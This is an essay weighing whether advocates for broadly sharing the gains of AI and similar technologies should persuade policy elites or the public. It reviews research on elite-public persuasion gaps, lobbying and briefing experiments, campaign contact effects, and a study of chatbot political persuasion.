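# Persuading Elites or Persuading the Public: Which Matters More for Sharing the Benefits of Transformative Technology

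## The question and how to compare two audiences

A transformative technology changes production or power across a whole society. Electricity was one, and many people expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to be another. How much ordinary people gain from such a technology depends partly on decisions about taxes, prices, ownership and public spending. Anyone who wants the gains to reach most people therefore has to persuade somebody, usually with little money or time. They can go directly to the people who make those decisions or advise on them (an inside strategy), or build public pressure on those people (an outside strategy).

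Neither audience is obviously the better one to persuade, because a few officials with a large effect each could outweigh millions of citizens with a tiny one, or the reverse. A national legislature may have several hundred members, and a bill can depend on a handful of them, so one good meeting might matter a great deal. But lobbyists want those meetings too, and a politician who agrees in private may still have donors who disagree. Hardly any citizens will ever change a law alone, but a government will lose office if enough of them stop supporting it.

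### The two audiences and the goal

Policy elites are people whose position lets them make or directly shape decisions. They differ enough that an argument that holds for some of them can fail for others. Legislators vote on laws and answer to voters. Civil servants draft and carry out the rules, and they keep their jobs when the government changes. The heads of large companies can decide a lot without any law, including what to charge for a new technology and who may use it. Experts don't make the decisions themselves, so they have influence only while decision-makers listen to them.

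The very rich are hard to classify because they can influence policy through campaign donations, a newspaper or a think tank, but their wealth does not give them the authority to decide it. Evidence that policy follows the wishes of the affluent therefore does not show what legislators or civil servants think, even where writers call all of these groups "elites".

The general public means ordinary citizens, who affect decisions mainly through votes, protest, contact with their representatives and what they choose to buy.

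A benefit is broadly shared when most people gain substantially from it. The gain may come as access (a power line to a poor farm), income (a yearly payment from a public fund) or public goods such as better hospitals. Sharing gains differs from preventing harm. Strict safety rules could make an AI system harmless but leave nearly all the profit with its owners, and a government could spread the proceeds of a dangerous technology very evenly. Sharing also differs from halting a technology, which leaves no gains to share. This affects the choice of audience, because a halt may need only one person with the power to refuse, whereas sharing usually needs a law, a budget and an administration that keeps paying out for years. Most recent writing on whom to persuade about AI concerns harm, so its conclusions may not apply to sharing benefits.

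### Two older statements of the choice

Hayek's *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949) makes a well-known case for starting with a small group. Friedrich Hayek, an economist and an opponent of socialism, wanted to know why it had done so well. He argued that it had everywhere begun with theorists rather than workers. Intellectuals had then taken it up, and only after long effort had they persuaded the working class. By his dating, socialist ideals governed the thinking of the more active intellectuals in Germany by the end of the nineteenth century, and in England and France by about the First World War. He thought it was then only a matter of time before politics followed. In his view, the parties of the Left had understood this and courted the intellectuals, while conservatives had tried to reach individual voters directly and usually failed.

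Hayek's intellectuals are not quite policy elites, however. He called them "professional secondhand dealers in ideas" and had in mind journalists, teachers, ministers of religion, broadcasters and novelists, along with doctors and scientists when they talk outside their own fields. They need no special knowledge, but they cover a wide range of subjects and encounter new ideas early. Most people, including experts, learn about everything beyond their own work through them. Persuading newspaper editors therefore means reaching a few people, but the effect comes largely through the public they inform.

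Hayek's evidence is thin for so strong a claim. He cites the order in which events happened in a few countries, but the growth of an industrial working class could have produced both the socialist intellectuals and the socialist votes. He also doesn't count the ideas that intellectuals adopted and nobody else did. He concedes that intellectuals have negligible power to swing the popular vote when they disagree with the current views of the masses. The process he describes takes decades, which is a serious drawback if the technology develops within years.

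He observed that free-market thinkers of his day had better access to people in power than socialists had, and he considered this a handicap. To keep their standing they had to appear "practical" and "sensible", so they gave up the larger proposals that might have changed opinion over a generation. Advocates of sharing gains who depend on the goodwill of ministers or company heads could likewise end up asking only for what those people already find reasonable.

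The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider started from conflict instead of ideas. The usual reference is his book *The Semisovereign People* (1960), but he had already set out its core in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957). He observed that when Harry joins a quarrel between Tom and Dick, the quarrel changes no matter what Harry does, because changing the number of participants always changes the balance of forces. He called the range of people involved the scope of a conflict. If the scope is narrow enough, the result is known in advance. Those who are winning therefore try to keep a dispute private, and losers who find their situation intolerable appeal to public authority. Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, a set of notes by graduate students on the 1960 book, illustrates the point with a street fight in which the man who is about to lose calls out to the crowd.

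On this view, people without capital who want a share of a technology's gains should want the public involved, because they are mostly absent when the matter stays among ministries and companies. *The Politics of Agenda-Building* (Cobb and Elder, 1971) quotes Schattschneider's estimate that about 90 per cent of the population cannot get into the "pressure system", his name for the politics of organised interest groups. The figure is an old guess about the United States.

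A mass audience can also change which options are considered, an effect that a vote count misses. Schattschneider held that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power", meaning that whoever decides which options are considered has already decided much of the result. Carpenter (2022), in *Agenda Democracy*, gives the example of the campaigns against slavery. Petitioners in Britain and the United States asked their legislatures to take up the issue, although much of the earlier debate had rested on the assumption that legislatures could not or should not do so. Carpenter advises judging such campaigns by whether they shifted the agenda over the longer run as well as by the laws they changed at the time.

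Widening a conflict does not always help the poor, though. Schattschneider's examples include opponents of public housing, who sought local referendums on housing projects to make the policy more visible. They too appealed to the public, but to stop a benefit from spreading. The weaker side has a reason to involve the public, but it cannot be sure the public will support it.

### A way to compare them

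Hayek and Schattschneider both give reasons for choosing an audience, and neither gives a quantity. A rough one is easy to write down:

Value of outreach = (people reached × share persuaded × effect of each persuaded person on the decision × benefit the decision spreads) ÷ cost

Leverage here means the effect of each persuaded person. For a bill in a legislature, it is the number of percentage points that one more supporter adds to the bill's chance of passing.

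Suppose an organisation briefs 100 officials about a bill that would share the proceeds of a new technology, and persuades 40 of them. If each persuaded official adds one percentage point to the bill's chance of passing, the briefings add 40 points. Suppose a public campaign for the same bill reaches a million people and persuades 2 per cent of them, or 20,000. If each of those citizens adds 0.002 points, the campaign also adds 40 points, so the better choice is whichever costs less.

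The result depends on how much leverage each citizen has. With everything else unchanged, if that leverage is 0.0002 points, the campaign yields 4 points, far fewer than the briefings. If it is 0.004 points, the campaign yields 80, twice as many as the briefings. We can't tell from ordinary experience which leverage figure is closer to the truth.

The other terms are much easier to fill in. Organisers know how many people they reached and what they spent, economists can estimate what a bill would pay out and to whom, and surveys can roughly measure persuasion. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about the risks of AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about human extinction had the least. A result like this helps a campaigner choose words, but it doesn't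 show how much another thousand supporters would advance a bill. Measuring that directly would require watching the same bill twice, once with the extra supporters and once without.

Scholars have long been stuck at this point. Cobb and Elder quote the political scientist Robert Dahl, who compared himself with Henry Luce, the publisher of *Time* and *Life*. Dahl did not know how to quantify their control over the alternatives put before voters at a national election, but he supposed that Luce had a thousand or ten thousand times more than he did. In the invented example, an official has 500 times the leverage of a citizen. If Dahl's ratios replace that figure and officials still count for one point each, the campaign falls from 40 points to 20 or 2. Dahl was guessing, and about a publisher's influence over the agenda, not an official's effect on a bill. Still, his two figures differ by a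 factor of ten, which is enough to reverse many decisions about where to spend money.

Leverage probably isn't fixed either. Trippenbach and colleagues, drawing on earlier political science, argue that elites and institutions settle an issue when the public pays it little attention, and that a popular mandate counts for more as attention rises. If so, the last thousand people a campaign persuades could matter more than the first thousand. Studies of how closely policy follows opinion give some indication of the average effect, but a campaigner needs to know the effect of persuading one more person.

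### When effects do not add up

The example also assumes that every convert adds the same amount, but in a vote, a convert's effect depends on how many others are in favour. Suppose the 100 officials are the whole of a legislature, and a bill needs 51 votes. If 10 members already support it, persuading 40 more brings the total to 50 and the bill still fails that day, whereas persuading 41 would pass it. The leverage of one more supporter is the chance that exactly 50 of the other members are in favour, which is large when the count is close and almost nil when the bill is sure to pass or sure to fail.

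Persuading citizens may also have little effect until their numbers pass a threshold. If 20,000 persuaded voters are spread evenly over 400 electoral districts, each district has 50, which few politicians would notice. If they are spread evenly over five closely fought districts, each has 4,000, which might be more than the sitting member's majority. Persuading the same number of people at the same average cost could therefore have no effect or a decisive one, depending on where they live.

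The effect on any single bill is also limited, because no bill can have more than a 100 per cent chance of passing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the briefings cost $400,000 and the campaign costs $4 million. Each percentage point gained from the briefings then costs $10,000. To match that price, the campaign would have to add 400 points, which is impossible on a single bill. An expensive public campaign is worth the money only if it affects several decisions or wins a bill that spreads a much larger benefit.

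That last possibility deserves more weight than it usually gets, because the benefit may depend on who was persuaded and by whom. A bill that officials pass quietly may be modest, for the reason Hayek gave about what people give up to gain access. But officials also have to carry out a law passed under public pressure, and Hayek noted that decisions about details often determine a policy's net effect. If civil servants are hostile to a generous law, it could end up providing very little.

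Another weakness of the formula is that it scores the audiences separately. Much of the public's effect passes through officials, so some of the campaign's 40 points may already be counted in the briefings' score, and adding the two scores would overstate the total. The two audiences may also need each other. A minister with a drafted bill can fail to pass it without public demand, and public demand can fail to bring change when there is no bill to support. Adding separate scores would then miss most of the total.

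### An attempt at a rating for AI

In 2026 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, tried to rank audiences for communication about AI safety. The contributor rated them on three criteria common in that community. Scale is how much an audience matters to the outcome, neglectedness is how little effort already goes into reaching it, and tractability is how readily more effort would produce results.

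| Audience | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | High, but mostly through policymakers | High | Uncertain |
| Policymakers and regulators | High and direct | Medium | Medium to high, given access |
| Staff and executives at AI laboratories | Very high per person | Low | Low |

The laboratories got a low mark because more information would change little there. A few hundred people make most of the important choices, but on this account they already know the arguments, and competition and commercial pressure keep them from acting. Policymakers do respond to evidence and briefings, but access to them is hard to get, and industry has it too. The contributor tentatively judged the public the most underrated audience, because so few people work on reaching it and its attitudes can be changed. Others on the site lean the other way. One commenter on *Messages,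 frames and messengers*, a proposal for a body that would help people talk to the public about AI, doubted that public engagement was the bottleneck and suggested that policy audiences might come first.

The contributor acknowledged that the ratings were judgements, and reported looking for a rigorous comparison of audiences for AI safety communication without finding one. The formula also shows a weakness in the ratings, which is that "tractability" combines the share of people persuaded with the leverage of each. The contributor thought the public easy to inform but the effect on outcomes unclear, so the "uncertain" rating for the public averages something fairly well known with something hardly known.

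Ratings made for safety also don't transfer neatly to sharing gains. A company that resists a costly safety test may be glad to sell cheap access to everybody, because more users mean more revenue, yet may fight a tax on its profits. The laboratories could therefore be easy to persuade about access but very hard to persuade about taxes. The contributor proposed improving on the ratings with desk research, a map of current spending and a few expert interviews. A spending map would show which audience is neglected, but not the value of persuading one more citizen. Estimating that requires evidence about what governments did after public opinion changed.

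## How policy elites change their views

In the invented comparison, briefings won over 40 of every 100 officials and a public campaign won over 2 of every 100 citizens. Officials may be that much easier to persuade, since a briefing allows more time than a leaflet. But they may also have heard every argument before, and an official who agrees may still do nothing. Political scientists have shown the same material to officials and ordinary citizens and compared whose views changed. They have also briefed and lobbied working politicians and studied what happened afterwards.

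### The same argument for both audiences

Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist, collected many such comparisons in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), which covers 162 treatments from 26 studies. A treatment is whatever the experimenter varies, such as a paragraph of argument that only half the participants read. Each experiment had to run in the same form on ordinary people and on a sample of elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants or military officers. Kertzer estimated each treatment's effect on each group and tested whether the two effects differed.

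The treatment's effects on elites and the public differed significantly in 39 of 162 tests, or 24 per cent. But 162 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold should produce about eight false positives even if the groups never differ. After a standard correction for this, 19 differences remained, or 12 per cent. Kertzer concluded that in the other 88 per cent of tests the treatment had effects of similar size on both groups.

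The result is attractive to a campaigner with a small budget, because testing a message on citizens is much cheaper than testing it on legislators. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, checked how robust it was. They dropped 23 treatments, most of them placebos, and merged similar ones from the same study, which left 90 estimates. The share of significant differences after correction rose from 12 to 23 per cent. They judged that Kertzer's result had held up in this part of the test.

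They also found a more serious problem, which is that most of the treatments had no detectable effect on either group. Only 28 of the effects were significant among the public, and only 30 among elites. When neither group responds to a treatment, the two look alike, but this is little evidence of how they would respond to an effective one. Among the 30 treatments that significantly affected elites, the effect on the public was different in 19, or 63 per cent. Among the 28 that affected the public, the two groups differed in 12, or 43 per cent. Where neither group was affected, they differed in 7 per cent of cases.

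The 63 per cent probably overstates how often the groups differ. Many of the elite samples were small, and in a small sample an effect often passes a significance test only because chance has exaggerated it. The 63 per cent is based on cases in which elites moved, so it includes some exaggerated elite effects, which will tend to differ from the public's. Guntermann and Lenz thought 30 cases were too few for a strong conclusion. They also compared the sizes of the gaps and ignored their direction, so the 63 per cent doesn't show whether elites were harder or easier to persuade.

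Kertzer's other claim, about how elite and public opinions compare before anyone tries to change them, has stronger support. In foreign policy surveys between 1975 and 2018, the correlation between elite and public answers fell as low as 0.38 in one year (1 would be a perfect match). Once Kertzer adjusted for demographic differences, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. In the experiments' control groups, which saw no treatment, Guntermann and Lenz found a correlation of 0.87 without any adjustment, on a wider range of subjects. *In a League of Their Own*, which draws on an experiment with Dutch local politicians and students, likewise describes politicians as deciding mostly as other people do, except in particular circumstances.

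A message that works on citizens is a reasonable first draft for a briefing. Researchers don't yet know whether it will work equally well on officials, because so few of the experiments that tested both groups included a message that worked on either.

*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) reports experiments that are more informative because the treatments had large effects. Participants read either a real newspaper op-ed arguing for a libertarian position or nothing, then answered questions about policy. The public sample was 3,571 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The elite sample was 2,181 people, including journalists, think-tank scholars, law professors, congressional staff, state legislative policymakers, lobbyists and financiers. Most of them advise, report or comment, and few have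 a vote in a legislature.

The effects below are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views normally vary.

| Subject of the op-ed | Effect on the public | Effect on elites |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on Amtrak and other infrastructure | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A flat income tax | 0.49 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Vouchers for veterans' health care | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| The benefits of Wall Street | 0.70 | 0.57 |

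Across these four op-eds, the public moved by 0.58 on average and elites by 0.28, about half as far. *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* later gave the public average as 0.52, but that figure includes a fifth op-ed, on climate change, which the elites never saw. Coppock and colleagues called the op-eds only "marginally more persuasive" among the public, which seems too mild for a gap of this size. But the gap depends on the question. When asked simply whether the government should spend more or less on transport and infrastructure, both groups moved by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale.

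Inattention doesn't explain the gap well. According to the corrected figures, elites spent an average of about 17 seconds less than the public on each piece. But they spent about 31 seconds more on the veterans piece, and their views still moved less than a quarter as far. Coppock and colleagues had expected smaller effects among elites because people who follow politics closely have already heard more of the arguments and hold steadier views. In both groups, about half the effect remained ten days later.

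If each official has hundreds of times the leverage of a citizen, it hardly matters that officials are half as easy to persuade. But everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, whereas an official may never read a campaigner's op-ed.

### Getting heard

An argument can fail to influence an official at four stages. The official may never receive it (access), not read it (attention), read it but not believe it (belief), or believe it but not act on it (action). Survey experiments mostly skip the first two stages because they give participants the text to read.

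The recruitment figures give a rough idea of what gets lost there. Coppock and colleagues emailed 32,498 addresses to recruit their elite sample, announced the survey in advance and sent two reminders. Only about 7 per cent of the people on the list completed it. Some replied that they were too busy or never took political surveys, and many journalists said their employers didn't allow it.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, had more success in person. They surveyed people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, where government staff and researchers meet to plan evaluations of development programmes. During breaks, 162 of 526 eligible participants (31 per cent) completed the survey, a number limited mainly by the length of the breaks. When the researchers emailed 479 people who had attended earlier workshops, 46 (10 per cent) took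 part. Agreeing to a survey isn't the same as agreeing to hear a case for a new law, but the difference suggests that asking in person matters a great deal.

The right person to reach may not be the most senior one. The policymakers in this sample were programme officers, monitoring specialists and mid-level ministry staff. Vivalt and Coville point out that their superiors have more authority but often have no time to read research, and may rely on briefings from such staff.

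For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email US state legislators about AI, varying at random whether a message offered a story or expert information. Both kinds of message attracted more engagement than a plain message about the think tank, and the stories did about as well as the expert information. This is useful to an organisation deciding what to write, but a click shows only that someone in the office, possibly an assistant, was curious. The results may also not apply to face-to-face briefings, such as those the campaign group ControlAI gives legislators, which take much more of an official's time.

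Some officials want evidence enough to give something up for it. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments run with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, which trains and represents local governments. In one, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, received tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States. They could give up some of the tickets to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, under the researchers' assumptions about the tickets' value. Because the tickets were the officials' own and not public money, this indicates personal interest more than what a town hall would pay.

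In their second experiment, the same researchers invited mayors to a 45-minute session on research at a national convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. The session competed with other training and with the chance to meet fellow politicians. Of the 881 mayors in the invited group, 37.9 per cent attended. Some of the others never received the invitation because the association had outdated contact details for them, so not all of the absent 62 per cent chose to stay away. Younger and university-educated mayors were more likely to attend. A voluntary briefing will therefore tend to reach a particular kind of official, who may not be the one whose support the policy needs.

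### From evidence to belief

Vivalt and Coville measured what officials do with evidence once they have it. They compared people's answers with a simple rule from probability theory, known as Bayesian updating:

New estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

The weight k lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how sure the person was beforehand and how precise the study is:

k = variance of the old belief ÷ (variance of the old belief + variance of the study result)

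Variance here measures uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a cash-payment programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, and a new study finds an increase of 4. If the official's range of uncertainty is as wide as the study's, k is 0.5 and the new estimate should be 3. If the official's range is only a third as wide, k falls to 0.1 and the estimate should rise only to 2.2. Someone who is already confident can therefore be reasonable in barely changing their estimate.

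The policymakers in the sample expected larger effects than the researchers did and were surer of their estimates, although they reported knowing less about the programmes. Respondents who were more certain changed their estimates less when they saw new results.

To see whether people also departed from the rule, the experimenters showed each participant invented results that were either two points better or two points worse than the participant had predicted. The results' margin of error also varied at random. People gave more weight to good news than to bad and paid too little attention to the margin of error. Together, these habits could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than the rule allows. The range they thought likely was also 31 per cent narrower than it should have been.

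Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in these habits between policymakers, aid staff and researchers. This fits Kertzer's view that elites reason much like other people, but only about a fifth of the 400 respondents were policymakers, too few to rule out a moderate difference. The groups did clearly differ in their initial beliefs. An advocate may therefore gain more by finding out what an official already expects than by worrying about whether officials think differently from other people.

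The Brazilian officials behaved a little differently. After learning a study's result, they moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it on average, and about a quarter didn't move at all. Hjort and colleagues found no general tendency to favour good news. The officials also gave more weight to larger studies, though still less than the Bayesian rule would suggest, by the researchers' rough calculation. Part of the difference may come from presentation. The Brazilian officials saw the number of people in each study, and Vivalt and Coville found in a separate test that people respond better to sample sizes than to equivalent margins of error. A briefing may therefore have more effect if it gives a trial's size, such as 20,000 households, than if it gives the trial's confidence interval.

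Knowledge can also make a politician harder to persuade. Pereira and Öhberg argue in *The Expertise Paradox*, based on two experiments with Swedish politicians, that representatives with more experience in a policy field are more confident in their own positions on it. They may then discount the opinions of voters who disagree. Misjudging what the public thinks is a separate problem, which Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025) found among foreign-policy elites in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*. An advocate trying to change a specialist committee's position may therefore face the politicians least willing to reconsider, though they also follow the argument most easily.

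Correcting an official's false belief may not change their opinion of a policy. Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* reports on work by Adam Thal, a political scientist who studied politicians' beliefs about their constituents' finances. Politicians overestimated how many constituents were struggling, but correcting the error barely changed their opinions. Because it concerns economic hardship, this finding is more relevant to sharing the gains from technology than most of the evidence on officials. The politicians learned that fewer people were struggling than they had thought, and news of greater hardship might have had more effect. Still, the result suggests that showing officials how badly people are doing may not be enough to win their support for sharing.

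### From belief to action

Few studies follow officials through to a decision, and the second Brazilian experiment is one of the best. The session for mayors covered reminder letters to taxpayers, which include the due date, a warning about possible fines and a note that most people pay on time. A local instructor explained several trials showing that such letters increase payment, and the mayors took home a short printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned mayors and tax officials to ask whether their towns sent reminders. The interviewers didn't know which towns had been in the invited group.

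In the control group of 937 towns, 31.7 per cent of those interviewed said their town sent the letters. Attending the session raised that by 10.3 percentage points. Tax officials gave nearly the same answer as mayors, which makes it less likely that the mayors were trying to please the researchers. The treatment group's estimates of how well the letters work were also about 20 per cent closer to the figure presented at the session than the control group's, and even tax officials who hadn't been invited had become more accurate.

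Of every 100 mayors invited, about 38 attended, and their attendance led about four more towns to use the letters. That is far below the 40 conversions per 100 in the invented example, although the two figures measure different things, because a mayor who adopts a policy has made the decision, while a persuaded legislator has supplied only one vote. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of attendance runs from about zero to 21 percentage points, so the true yield could be anything from no towns to about eight per 100 invitations.

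The experiment doesn't establish that the evidence itself led mayors to adopt reminder letters. Some mayors may have learned at the session that the letters existed, although about a third of towns already used them. The session may also have drawn mayors' attention to tax collection in general, but they were no more likely to adopt another common measure, financial incentives for paying on time. Hjort and colleagues accept that a plain recommendation from a trusted source might have worked equally well. If so, a trusted advocate with a short message could be as persuasive as one with a long report.

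Results from US state legislatures are more mixed. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer briefed randomly chosen legislators and found that they became more likely to cosponsor the relevant bills. In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019), he reported that positions also spread from briefed legislators to their colleagues, because legislators take cues from each other. Counting only the briefed legislators would therefore understate the effect of the briefings. However, cosponsoring a bill only requires a legislator to sign on to it, which is much easier than defending it against a party leader.

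In *Social Lobbying*, Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022) varied where lobbyists met legislators. Legislators were more supportive when the meeting took place in a social setting than in their offices. The content of the argument can't easily explain that difference. Officials may listen longer in a relaxed setting, or they may come to like the lobbyist and want to help. If personal relations matter that much, groups that can afford regular dinners with officials have an advantage that other groups won't remove by presenting better evidence.

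Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer's *The Limits of Lobbying* reports four field experiments in two state legislatures, which found no effect on what legislators did. One of the three had earlier found that briefings worked, so an author's general scepticism is unlikely to explain the results. Persuasion could have failed at any of the four stages. Some legislators may never have taken in the message, and others may have accepted it but followed their party. Without measures of attention and belief, a campaigner can't tell whether to rewrite the message or abandon the tactic. The results do count against any plan that assumes a meeting with a legislator will win their vote.

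Legislators may also learn much of what they know about policy through the legislature itself. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025) found that legislators seem to base their votes on accurate beliefs about policy. It attributes this to the legislature's institutions and processes, not to legislators knowing more or learning better than the general public. If that is right, the value of briefing members individually depends on what they would have learned from the legislature anyway. Briefing the people who prepare material for all members might achieve more.

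The officials in the Brazilian field experiment and in these state legislatures were elected politicians, so the results may not hold for civil servants and are even less likely to hold for the heads of large companies.

### When the official has something to lose

Reminder letters were an easy case. Hjort and colleagues chose them partly because they cost little, were simple to introduce and weren't obviously politically sensitive. The researchers warn that evidence may have less effect on policies without those advantages. The mayors had also told them that they wanted more tax revenue, which the letters brought in. The experiment therefore shows the effect of information that helps officials get something they already want.

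The result may not extend to harder cases, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an official adopts a reform whenever its believed benefit exceeds the official's personal loss from it, measured in the same units. A good briefing raises the believed benefit from 4 to 7. If the loss would be 5, the briefing changes the decision. If the loss would be 1, the official would have adopted the reform anyway, and if it would be 20, the official refuses even after the briefing. The briefing has the same effect on belief in each case, but it changes the decision only when the loss is between 4 and 7.

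For a cheap technical reform, many officials may be in or near that range because they have no strong reason to refuse and have never looked into it. A tax on a technology company's profits may be different if the company pays for a party's campaigns, or if the minister hopes to work there later. Officials can then agree with everything in a briefing and still vote against the tax. The briefing would look successful if judged by its effect on opinion, even though nobody would receive the benefit.

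In *Elitism versus Populism*, Bram (2025) tested what politicians say they would do when a principle conflicts with power. The five experiments involved about 300 state legislators, 900 local officials and 1,800 members of the public in the United States. Bram first asked local officials and the public general questions, such as whether a majority has a duty to respect the rights of the minority. The officials gave more democratic answers than the public, as politicians had in decades of earlier surveys.

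The difference largely disappeared when the questions became specific. In three of the experiments, Bram described nearly identical situations and varied only whether the respondent's own party held the majority. Politicians and citizens were similarly willing to entrench their own side. The tendency was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in highly competitive districts and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening. Campaigners have the most to gain from persuading a few thousand voters in competitive districts, but the politicians who represent those districts may also be the least willing to support anything that helps the other party.

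The remaining two experiments measured what respondents would give up to oppose an undemocratic policy. Local officials seemed to care more about their party winning the next presidential election than about opposing a ban on all their political opponents running for statewide office. They cared less about their own salaries than about fair elections. Losing power may therefore be a bigger obstacle than losing income, at least for local politicians. But people may also be reluctant to tell a researcher that they would trade a principle for pay. All these results come from survey answers, and politicians also face party discipline and publicity in a real vote.

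Bram studied the rules of political competition, not the division of economic gains, so the parallel with sharing is only partial. A yearly payment to every citizen needn't weaken the party that introduces it, and might make that party more popular. But some ways of sharing do shift power, for instance by giving workers or local governments a source of income that the ruling party doesn't control. An official's warm response to the general idea of sharing is weak evidence of how that official would vote on those policies.

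When officials stand to lose a lot personally by supporting a policy, more evidence is unlikely to change their decision. In the invented calculation, another excellent briefing might raise the benefit an official expects from 7 to 9, but an official who faces a personal loss of 20 would still refuse. An advocate could instead try to reduce that loss, perhaps by writing the bill so that it takes effect after the next election, or by showing that enough voters would reward the official for supporting it.

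## How the general public changes its views

Supporting a policy can do an official less harm if enough voters want it and will act on that. The hypothetical public campaign persuaded 2 per cent of the million people it reached. Real campaigns have sometimes done far worse and sometimes rather better, and much depends on what they ask people to decide.

### Votes for candidates and votes on measures

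Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 49 field experiments on American campaigns, including nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign mailed, phoned or visited a random selection of voters, and researchers compared their choices with those of similar voters the campaign had not contacted. The table gives the average effects in the earlier studies, in percentage points of the vote.

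| Type of contest and contact | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, effect measured soon after | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, effect measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

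The best guess is that campaign contact close to a general election persuades about one voter in 800. The most optimistic reading of the evidence is one in 175. In Kalla and Broockman's own nine experiments, run with a national canvassing organisation, the average effect was zero. Those canvassers spoke to voters on their doorsteps, so unread leaflets can't explain the result.

Ballot measures, in which people vote directly on a policy, look much more promising. At these average effects, a campaign that contacts 100,000 voters would gain about 130 extra votes for a candidate but about 3,200 for a measure. More than half of the ballot estimates come from a single study of mailings, so the ballot average is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. That study did include tax measures, though, and found that a mailing about an income tax measure moved the vote by 2.3 points and one about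 property tax moved it by 1.6.

Campaigns for candidates can sometimes do better than average by finding out early who is persuadable. The canvassing organisation ran experiments months before the 2016 election, saw which groups responded, and sent its canvassers back to them. According to Scholars Strategy Network (2017), this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race in one state than choosing voters from polls and intuition. But Kalla and Broockman found that the method identified persuadable groups in only some elections, and few organisations can afford it.

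### Changing a view without changing a vote

Survey experiments on policy are more encouraging. Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, reports that an op-ed, a video or a summary of research typically moves people about five percentage points towards the position it supports. Republicans and Democrats, young and old, start far apart but move in the same direction. None of his experiments found a group whose opposition hardened after reading or hearing an unwelcome argument, although many psychologists had expected such a reaction.

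Coppock also argues that groups move by about the same amount, but the evidence for this is weaker. After the op-ed for a flat income tax, Republicans in the public sample moved 1.13 points on a seven-point scale and Democrats moved 0.54. He treats these effects as qualitatively similar, though the effect on Republicans was about twice as large. The better-supported finding for campaigners is that arguing with opponents is unlikely to make things worse.

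Both sets of results can be right, because a vote for a candidate depends on much more than one policy. Suppose a voter rates a yearly payment from AI profits at 47 out of 100, and a leaflet raises that to 52. If her party opposes the payment, she will probably still vote for her party, since she agrees with it on most other things. In a referendum on the payment itself, the same five-point increase could change her vote from no to yes.

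Competition also matters. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the last weeks of a general election, voters have already heard from the news what they will remember, so they learn little from another leaflet. Competition can't be the whole explanation, because most of the primaries and ballot measures in their data were also closely fought. Those contests differed in having no party labels to separate the options. But voters also tend to know less about a ballot measure than about a presidential candidate, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the label and how much from unfamiliarity.

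The effects of persuasion also fade. Coppock finds that between a third and a half of the effect remains ten days after people read or watch something persuasive. In the one study he followed for 30 days, the effect fell no further after day ten. A five-point gain might therefore shrink to about two points by the time anyone has to make a decision, and the gain from campaigning early in an election can disappear entirely. An advocate with a small budget should probably spend it shortly before a legislature votes on a bill, although the other side may be spending by then too.

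*Durably Reducing Transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) found that a conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In a trial with 501 voters in South Florida, 56 canvassers went door to door and asked people to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider what that might be like for a transgender person. Support for a law against discrimination also rose, and it stayed higher after voters had seen opposing arguments.

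This may not carry over to taxes or payments. The canvassers tried to change how people felt about a group, which didn't require anyone to accept a claim about economics or trust a government to deliver anything. The method is also slow, since each conversation needs a trained canvasser and someone who answers the door.

### Conversations with AI systems

Chatbots can hold persuasive conversations without trained people, who are in short supply. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 UK adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a fixed position, and people rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion towards the model's position by 9.4 points compared with a control group,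 or by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of one widely used model, GPT-4o, remained.

A shift of 9.4 points is a change in the average score, not the percentage of people who changed sides. If 100 people each move from 30 to 39, the average rises by nine points but the policy gains no new supporters. The "share persuaded" in the formula for comparing audiences therefore has to come from another measure, such as the share of people who move from opposing a policy to supporting it.

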